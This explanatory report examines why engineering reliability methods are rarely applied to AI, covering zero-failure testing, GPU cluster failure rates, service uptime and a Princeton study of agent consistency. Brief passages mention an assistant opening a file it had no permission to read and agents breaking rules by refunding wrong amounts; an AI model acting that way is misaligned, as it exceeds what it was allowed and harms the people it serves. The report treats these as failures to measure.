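# Why established reliability measurement methods are seldom adopted for AI systems

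## What it means to measure reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces reliability theory to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers who needed to set profitable rates. Engineers now apply it to fuel pumps, factory tools and microprocessors.

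NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's framework for managing AI risk, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, and it differs from the engineers' definition only in minor details of wording. It defines accuracy separately, as the closeness of results to the true values. AI developers mostly report something closer to accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the average rate of task success as the dominant way to evaluate agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools. Engineers have had methods for measuring reliability for decades, but AI developers seldom adopt them.

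### The parts of a reliability claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. If any of these is missing, a reliability figure means little.

A failure is a departure from correct service, and someone has to define what counts as one before measuring starts, because people tend to reclassify awkward cases afterwards. The NIST handbook leaves the definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. They will soon agree on one for a pump, but they may not for an AI assistant. A wrong answer is a failure, but it is less clear how to count a refusal, or a right answer that the assistant reached by opening a file it had no permission to read. Pan and colleagues count the unauthorised action as a failure, and they count it as a success when the system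 notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. They also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. That rule is harder to apply because, as they concede, a fluent written chain of reasoning can be made up after the fact.

Engineers describe a system's conditions of use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand the system meets in real use and the share of each. A demand is one occasion on which the system is asked to do its job, such as a request or a task. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) adds that an AI system's training data also define its operating environment, so a reliability claim may not cover an object that never appeared in those data.

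Evidence of reliability includes both the number of failures and the exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Ten failures in a hundred demands indicate much lower reliability than ten in a million. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in calls for an algorithm, use cycles for a whole AI system, and miles for a driverless car. A failure rate can't be calculated without exposure, which Pan and colleagues observe that people rarely record for AI systems.

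### Why an average score falls short

Suppose a retailer tests two AI assistants on the same 1,000 customer requests, 100 of which ask for a refund. Both get 950 right, a score of 95%. Assistant A's 50 mistakes are all on refund requests, while B's are spread at random over the whole set. If 40% of real requests concern refunds, A will fail on 20% of all requests and B will still fail on 5%. A's failure rate rises even though the assistant hasn't changed, because an average score depends on the mix of requests in the test set, and this one had too few refund requests.

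The score also leaves out the stated period. If a customer's order needs twenty steps from B, and B's failures are independent, the chance that all twenty go well is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the scoring program compares only the text of the replies, it also counts a refund that the assistant pays out twice as a success, provided the message is polite and accurate each time.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. This difference matters to the retailer. Based on the test, it could send refund requests to a person and keep A for the rest. It can't do the same with B, because nobody knows in advance which requests B will get wrong.

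### Two measures and their margins of error

For a system that acts when called upon, the basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a randomly drawn real demand ends in failure. For a system that runs continuously, engineers use the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is operating time divided by the number of failures during that time. An online AI service can need both, with the probability of failure on demand for the requests it answers and MTBF for the machines that run it.

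Either figure is an estimate, and a rough one when there are few failures. The NIST handbook gives the example of a system that failed twice in 800 hours, for an estimated MTBF of 400 hours. The 90% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 90% of repeated trials, runs from 127 to 2,251 hours. The handbook notes that customers usually care only about the lower limit, which contracts often use. If the system had not failed in those 800 hours, there would be no upper limit, and the lower limit at 95% confidence would be 267 hours, because a system with a shorter MTBF would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test.

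The same arithmetic applies to demands, as long as failures are rare. Two failures in 1,000 demands give an estimated failure rate of 0.2%, with a 90% interval from about 0.04% to 0.63%. A team that tells customers only that its system is "99.8% reliable" on this evidence leaves out the wide interval around that estimate, from about 99.37% to 99.96%.

### How much testing a claim takes

Safety engineers often require a test with no failures, because that is the shortest test that can support a given reliability claim. The formula for its length takes a few lines to derive.

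Suppose the probability of failure on demand is p. One demand then goes well with probability 1 − p. If demands are independent, n of them in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Now let C be the confidence the tester wants, say 95%. The test should be long enough that a system with failure probability p would get through it by luck no more often than 1 − C, here 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms on both sides gives

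n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

which the tester rounds up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, a claim that fewer than 1 demand in 100 fails takes 299 demands without failure. For 1 in 1,000 it takes 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it takes 29,956. When p is small, the answer is close to 3 divided by p, so each further factor of ten in the claim costs ten times the testing. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, use the relation in the other direction, to find what a team may claim after a given number of clean tests; 500 of them support a failure probability of at most about 0.6%. They note that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of this kind.

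*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this particular software has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor writes down beliefs about the failure probability before the test and updates them on the result. The answer therefore depends partly on those initial beliefs.

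Passing the test without a failure is also hard. A system that truly fails once in 10,000 demands has only a 74% chance of passing the 2,995-demand test, so a team wants a system about ten times more reliable than it hopes to claim. If the team allows one failure, the same system passes about 92% of the time, but the test grows to about 4,740 demands, by the factors in the NIST handbook.

All this rests on assumptions, and they are where the method is most open to attack.

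The tester has to draw the demands at random from real use, in the proportions of the operational profile. Otherwise the result applies to some other mix, as with the retailer's test set. Random sampling also allows for some demands being harder than others. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages. Its simulated test set held equal numbers of people of each age from 12 to 17. The paper acknowledges that such software is not equally likely to err at every age, and so treats the formula as a rule of thumb. If the test set had been drawn at random from a shop's real customers under 18, the unequal difficulty would not have mattered, because p would be the average over that mix.

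Demands also have to be independent. Salako and Zhao write that this is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings in effect reset between them. But failures can cluster, because a run of similar inputs may all trigger the same fault. Salako and Zhao model this by adding the probability that a failure is followed directly by another. If the true failure probability is 1 in 100 and the chance of a repeat is 90%, their formula gives the system about a 73% chance of passing the 299-demand test, compared with 5% if failures were independent. An AI agent that carries its memory from one task into the next does not reset, so its demands may not be independent.

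The system must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply.

### The wider family of methods

The failure-free test is one of many reliability methods. Pan and colleagues list the classical ones in a table that shows how each applies to AI and which terms need reinterpreting. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways a system can fail, with the cause, effect, detection and control of each. For AI, it has to cover the system's memory, its behavior and the interfaces between its parts. They pair it with the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a loop that records each failure and checks whether its repair worked, and they note that incident reports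 need to be accompanied by a measure of how much the system was used. Change detection looks for a shift in a stream of outputs, but successive AI outputs often depend on one another, which makes the usual statistics unreliable. Recurrent-event models describe repeated failures of one system, with exposure measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls. A reliability case is the written argument that ties the evidence together, and for AI it stops being valid when the model or its tools change.

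Accelerated testing makes failures more frequent on purpose, so that fewer runs are needed. In an example from the programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a harsher test that raises the failure rate from 1% to 30% reduces the runs needed for 99% confidence that a repair has lowered the failure rate from 458 to 13. The tester then has to know how failures under stress relate to failures in ordinary use. For heat, engineers can convert between the two with the Arrhenius equation. For the stresses that Pan and colleagues list for AI, which include reworded questions and content planted to mislead, the relation has to be found by experiment. Reliability growth is a measured fall in the failure rate as people find and repair faults. In an example from the NIST handbook, ten failures occur in 1,500 hours, most of them early. Dividing the hours by the failures gives an MTBF of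 150 hours, while a growth model puts it at about 310 hours by the end of the test. For AI, the "repair" may be a round of retraining or a stricter limit on what an agent may do.

### From knowing a method to adopting it

A method can be known in a field long before anyone relies on it, so it helps to distinguish methods that are known, tried and adopted. A method is known when people who work on AI have described it for AI systems, as Pan and colleagues do in their table. It is tried when somebody has run it on such a system. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues did this when, in addition to their simulation, they ran zero-failure tests of two age-estimation algorithms on a set of face images, with the certification of commercial products in mind. A method is adopted when an organisation runs it routinely and the result can change a decision. The acceptance tests in the NIST handbook meet that standard,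 because a factory monitors a new tool for weeks or months and the supplier may owe a penalty if the tool fails too often. Companies can adopt a method without telling anyone, so a method's absence from public documents is weaker evidence than a published result.

Four possible explanations for a stall between these steps in AI predict somewhat different things. If the cause is incentives, methods should be adopted only where the party that builds or runs the system also pays for its failures. If the cause is a lack of standards, adoption should follow once a regulator or customer requires a figure and specifies how to obtain it. If the cause is cost, teams should measure modest failure rates but give up on very low ones, because of the factor of ten in the formula. Finally, people may be able to explain a method and afford it, yet never make it part of their work, perhaps because no one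 has the job of doing so.

The explanations can overlap. A team may also be right to skip a method that doesn't fit its system. If a developer replaces its model every few weeks, or if nobody can agree on what a correct answer would be, the assumptions behind a failure-free test may not hold long enough for the result to be useful.

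## Training clusters and online services, where AI companies do measure reliability

AI companies routinely count failures in the clusters of chips that train their models and in the online services through which customers use those models. The clusters are the clearest case of companies adopting established reliability measurement methods, because the engineers who run them have published their failure rates and what they did about the failures.

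A company trains a large language model on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). The GPUs work in step and keep exchanging results, so a single broken one can stop them all. Engineers then replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The cluster has to repeat any work done since that checkpoint.

### Why large jobs fail so often

Suppose each chip fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that its MTBF is 1/λ. The probability that one chip runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). A job on N chips keeps going only if all of them do. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

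(e^(−λt))^N = e^(−Nλt)

which is the formula for a single component with a failure rate of Nλ. The job therefore fails N times as often as one chip, and its MTBF is the chip's MTBF divided by N.

A large cluster can fail often even when each of its components is reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to communicate, cites an estimate that if each network link has a mean life of five years, the first link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail in less than half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

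Meta's training of its Llama 3 model shows the same effect in practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned and 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs (16,384 in the paper's table of configurations). On average, an unexpected interruption occurred about every 3.1 hours. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is one per 50,700 GPU-hours, or almost six years of work by one GPU with its share of the servers, network and software. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

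The estimate is also fairly precise because it is based on 419 failures. If the failures were independent and came at a constant rate, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 3.4 hours. In the NIST example with two failures, the upper end of the interval was almost eighteen times the lower. Meta did not need to run a separate test, because the failures occurred during ordinary training.

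Dividing by N is less dependable when engineers apply one cluster's failure rate to another. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for two older models, BLOOM and OPT. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, gives a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts these figures to a common measure, assuming eight GPUs per server as in the Llama 3 cluster.

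| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (GPU failures only) | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT | 992 | under 8.4 hours | under 8,300 |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |

The last column varies about tenfold, so GPUs differ in reliability, teams count different events, or both. A team planning a job therefore needs the failure rate of its own cluster.

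The last two rows also suggest that Meta's clusters became more reliable. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 2.3 in the later job. Faulty GPUs were the largest cause in the Llama 3 job, with 148 of the 419 interruptions. In the later job they ranked fourth, at 7.4%, and memory faults ranked first. Salpekar and colleagues credit the GPUs' lower ranking to earlier work on specific failure modes and the aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. The improvement looks like reliability growth, though the two jobs may differ in other ways.

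### Setting the checkpoint interval

Engineers use mean time between failures (MTBF) to decide how often to save a training run's progress. Saving takes time away from training, but if they save too rarely, each failure destroys hours of work.

Let δ be the time that one save takes, M the job's MTBF and T the time between saves. Saving uses up a fraction δ/T of the cluster's time. Failures come once every M hours, and each destroys T/2 of work on average, because it is equally likely to strike at any point between two saves. The total fraction wasted is therefore about

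δ/T + T/(2M)

as long as both δ and T are much smaller than M. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the interval that wastes least:

T = √(2δM)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* discusses checkpointing but gives no usable figure for δ. With an assumed δ of one minute and M at 186 minutes, T is about 19 minutes, and the cluster wastes about 10% of its time, half on saving and half on repeated work. Saving every five minutes would waste 21%, and saving every two hours 33%. An engineer who mistakenly used the MTBF of one GPU as M would save every 41 hours, and the job would fail about 13 times in that period.

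Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. By the formula, one-minute checkpoint saves would have used up the remaining 10% even without counting restart time, so each of Meta's saves probably held up training for less than a minute. Its engineers write that they shortened both checkpointing and job startup.

Reliability measurements led Meta to change how it trains models on 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the MTBF at 18 minutes and the time to recover at 10, leaving 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%, before counting work lost since the last save. The same approach had achieved 95% to 97% at 32,000 GPUs. They divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training.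 In their evaluation with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

The 18-minute MTBF is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues describe it once as an estimate and once as production data. Scaling up the failure rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs gives an MTBF of about 50 minutes. With that MTBF, the old design would already have reached 80%, and the new one about 94%. A network that spans several buildings may fail more often per GPU, which could explain part of the gap. An error of a factor of three in the MTBF would change how much the redesign helped.

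### Faults that raise no alarm

A halted job is easy to notice, but some hardware faults let training continue with wrong numbers. Engineers call this silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it.

In the later Meta job, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. One fault affected 32 of the model's two trillion parameters. To find such machines sooner, they built a tool that repeats the same training steps on a server and checks for differences in the results, using settings that should always make them identical.

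The simple model treats all chips as alike, but seven bad machines caused far more than their share of the failures. Removing such machines helps more than saving more often.

Other faults stop or slow the work without an error message. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs in which GPUs sit idle until somebody notices that training has halted. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, watches for fivefold jumps in the measures that track training progress. It credits ByteDance's system with 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

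### Uptime and error budgets

Teams that run online services usually measure reliability by uptime, the share of time during which the service works. They often set a service-level objective, a target for a measured quantity over a stated period. An objective of 99.9% uptime over 30 days allows for outages 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes. This allowance is called the error budget. A team can release risky changes while most of the budget remains, but once it is used up, the team holds back releases and works on stability. Teams can also count requests instead of minutes, in which case 99.9% means a 0.1% probability of failure on demand.

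OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish their uptime. The table shows figures from their status pages (OpenAI, 2026; Anthropic, 2026) and the downtime each figure would amount to over 30 days. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Outage per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
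| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 8.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |

ChatGPT would have just met a 99.9% objective, while claude.ai would have used about six times its error budget even in the better of its two periods. The comparison between companies is rough because the periods differ and OpenAI averages across all customer tiers, models and error types. OpenAI warns that individual customers may see different results. Its figures also predate July 2026, when The Next Web (2026) reported the company's fourth disruption in four days.

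Neither status page shows a target next to the measured uptime, so an outsider can't tell whether a month of low uptime delays a release. The companies routinely measure uptime, but the public evidence that these measurements change decisions is weaker than it is for training clusters.

Uptime also doesn't show how often a service fails. A service has 99.9% uptime over 30 days whether it has one 43-minute outage or 43 one-minute outages. If outages come at random, an agent that needs the service for ten hours without a break has about a 99% chance of avoiding an outage in the first case and about a 55% chance in the second.

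### Failure rates from a public status page

MTBF would show that difference. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) calculated it for OpenAI in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*. Their framework divides an AI system into five parts: data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people. Before release, engineers look for ways each part can fail. Afterwards, they measure how often it fails and how quickly it recovers. The framework also includes the probability of failure on demand and the cost of downtime, which is hours of outage times revenue lost per hour. It adds a measure for AI, the mean time until incoming data have drifted so far from the training data that accuracy falls.

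To try out the framework, they collected 91 failure events from OpenAI's status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024. They assigned 42 to software, 23 to computing and 14 to the model, with the rest spread over data and human support. Seventeen of the software events concerned ChatGPT, giving it a mean time between failures of 10 days. They linked seven of the 17 to surges in demand.

The MTBF depends heavily on how they sorted the events. Including the nine ChatGPT failures they listed under computing and the one under data gives 27 failures in 173 days, or one every 6.4 days, which is closer to what a user would have experienced. As outsiders, they had to infer the categories, and they acknowledge that the analysis is subjective and the data limited. They measured exposure in days because the status page doesn't report the number of requests. If ChatGPT handled twice as many requests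 in October as in May, the same MTBF would mean half as many failure events per request.

Microsoft's engineers can use internal records instead. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined the company's incidents and found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in its language-model services.

Mishra and colleagues define failure as any deviation from expected performance, and give an incorrect output as an example. Yet the failure modes they list for ChatGPT, such as overload, excessive captcha requests and an unavailable voice feature, include no wrong answers, because OpenAI's status page, their source, listed none. Similarly, Anthropic's incident log for 3 to 17 November 2026 records failed log-ins, delayed payments and even four minutes of overload on two models, but no case of Claude answering incorrectly. The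 retailer's assistant that fails on a fifth of real requests could have 100% uptime if it always replied.

### Who pays, and what counts as a failure

The case fits the explanation that companies adopt reliability methods where they pay for the failures themselves. A ten-minute stall on 100,000 GPUs wastes about 16,700 GPU-hours, and the company training the model pays for them. Salpekar and colleagues call 44% effective training time "unacceptable" and give low efficiency as the reason for their redesign. Smaller teams also prepare for failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open-source model trained on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week and four spare servers kept ready. Outages in online services also cost the provider money. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents in language-model services, lists lost revenue, higher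 support costs and damage to reputation.

But hardware failures may be easier to define than wrong answers, and companies might measure wrong answers too if they knew how to count them.

Silent data corruption helps to separate the two explanations. It is hard to detect and can take days to trace, yet Meta, which was paying for the damage, counted it and built a tool to find it. The corruption is easy to define, though, because the same calculation should return the same numbers every time. Engineers have no such reference when a question has many acceptable answers.

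A better test would be a failure that is easy to define but mainly harms the customer, such as program code that doesn't run or a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. If difficulty of definition were the only obstacle, providers could publish rates for these failures as they do for outages, but neither status page includes them. The companies may track such errors privately, and they often can't see what happens to an answer after the customer receives it. With those reservations, the evidence favours incentives as the reason companies measure failures at all, while ease of definition helps explain why they started with hardware and outages.

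## Benchmark scores and the missing repeat runs

AI companies count hardware faults and outages, but most of what outsiders know about wrong answers comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, but a tester who runs each task only once can't see this.

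### What repeated runs measure

Two agents can each succeed 90% of the time on a benchmark but differ in consistency. The steady agent fails the same tenth of the tasks on every run and succeeds at the rest. The erratic agent has a one in ten chance of failing any task on each run. If the tester runs each task once, both agents score about 90%.

Repeat runs distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. One measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the others, so its pass^8 is 0.90. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

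Readers can easily confuse pass^k with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The erratic agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 1, while the steady agent's is still 0.90. Ranking the erratic agent higher makes sense for a programmer who can test eight drafts of a program and keep one that works, but not for an airline whose agent pays out a refund on the first attempt.

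Another measure is outcome consistency. The results of repeated attempts at one task have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and outcome consistency is the average of this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore has a consistency of 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is half of one minus the consistency, or 18% for the erratic agent.

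The probability of failure on demand is a separate quantity from both measures, and it is 10% for both agents on randomly drawn tasks. If eight customers each bring a random task, either agent has a 43% chance of serving them all correctly. The agents differ when a task is repeated. The steady agent's owner can send the known failures to a person, as the retailer can with assistant A. A customer of the erratic agent can usually get a correct result by trying again, if somebody notices that the first was wrong.

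The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Estimating pass^8 directly takes at least eight runs of each task. Estimating consistency takes only two, but with few runs the estimate tends to be too high because results can agree by luck. With K runs per task, the estimate exceeds the true value by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. At five runs, a task the agent passes half the time scores 0.20 instead of 0, and the erratic agent scores about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

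### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, built a wider set of measures around repeated runs. They surveyed industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and derived four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and May 2026.

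The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. Another model reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The team also injected faults such as timeouts into the agents' tools and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated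 its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The table shows the twelve metrics and the range of scores across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest to highest |
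|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure on each run | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Same mix of actions on each run | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Same sequence of actions on each run | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time on each run | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
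| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy kept when the wording changes | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43 to 0.84 |
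| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The researchers conclude that over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

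Outcome consistency was low even for recent models. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, with an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60. After correction for the small number of runs, two attempts by GPT-5.5 at the same GAIA question ended differently about a quarter of the time. Across runs, the agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order in which they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the paper suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

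Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA. Discrimination is the chance that an agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No agent averaged above 0.75. An agent's average confidence can match its success rate of about 70% even if its ratings don't separate successes from failures, and its owner then can't use those ratings to decide which results a person should check.

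The robustness scores are harder to interpret because the fault test, on which 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95, may have been easy. The paper describes putting a fault into 20% of calls to a tool. In its pseudocode, the testing software, rather than the agent, then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real code works the same way, all three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures.

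The rewordings can also make a task easier. One GAIA-style example is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings names Paris. The agent then has less to work out, so any change in accuracy reflects the easier task as well as the new wording.

On safety, the newest models broke rules least often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.936, so the agent broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks. The average severity of those violations was 0.6, on a scale where a medium-severity violation counts as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. A company would probably find this unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

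The team lists several limitations. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents perform, different software around the same models could give different results, and running the models at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The team offers its metrics as working measures because it doubts that the classical definition of reliability can be applied to agents yet.

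Readers also found a mistake in the preprint's consistency formula, which the team corrected. The formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. A task solved four times out of five scored 0 in the preprint and 0.36 in the final version, so the two sets of consistency figures aren't comparable. The final version also added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. The tracker had no results yet for Claude Opus 4.8 and listed no newer models.

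### Whether capable models become reliable anyway

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will come with capability. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and its confidence is well calibrated if it states 100% on every task. If models are approaching that point, separate reliability tests are a waste of money.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. For example, three agents on the tracker have accuracies of 49.9%, 50.3% and 52.8% but outcome consistencies of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73.

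But the tracker's figures also support the objection, and more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable overall. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On GAIA alone, it is about 0.76.

Part of this correlation is built into the metrics. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it takes when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. The erratic agent's 0.64 is therefore the lowest possible score at 90% accuracy, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score as low as zero.

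GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.2 illustrate this on τ-bench. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for the older model. GPT-5.5 reached 79.5% and 0.829. The gain in accuracy raised the lowest possible consistency from 0.04 to 0.35, but measured consistency rose by only 0.03. With 26 tasks, even that gain could be due to chance, because a drop from five successes to three on a single task lowers average consistency by 0.037.

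The Brier score also rises with accuracy. It is one minus the average squared gap between stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that stated 79.5% confidence on every task and was right 79.5% of the time would score 0.837, compared with GPT-5.5's 0.844, even though its stated confidence would not help its owner spot failures.

Low accuracy has a similar effect on consistency, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks and tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Another solved 25.7% and had an overall reliability of 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.79. By the classical definition, an agent that fails three times in four is very unreliable. Anyone choosing an agent by these scores therefore also has to consider its accuracy.

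The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is also hard to test, because the two have no common unit. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.08. Whether 0.08 is a small gain depends on how the team built its scale. The tracker also describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors. That fits poorly with the score for GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning, which seems to be 0.72, but the team may have meant the version with more reasoning.

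Arithmetic is a better argument for separate tests than this trend. Small failure rates add up over a long job, as they did in the retailer's twenty-step order. As agents become more accurate, companies can give them more jobs and longer ones. If the number of attempts grows as fast as accuracy improves, companies still need to know the failure rate.

### How often anyone repeats the runs

Repeated runs are useful only if researchers report the spread of results. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests. In the other 84%, readers can't tell from the article whether one model's lead over another is more than luck.

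*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study, says that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability. Some developers do repeat their runs, though. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, as an average of 25 trials. Averaging makes the score more precise but discards information about consistency. With 25 results for each task, Anthropic could calculate pass^8 without more runs, but readers can't calculate it from the published average alone.

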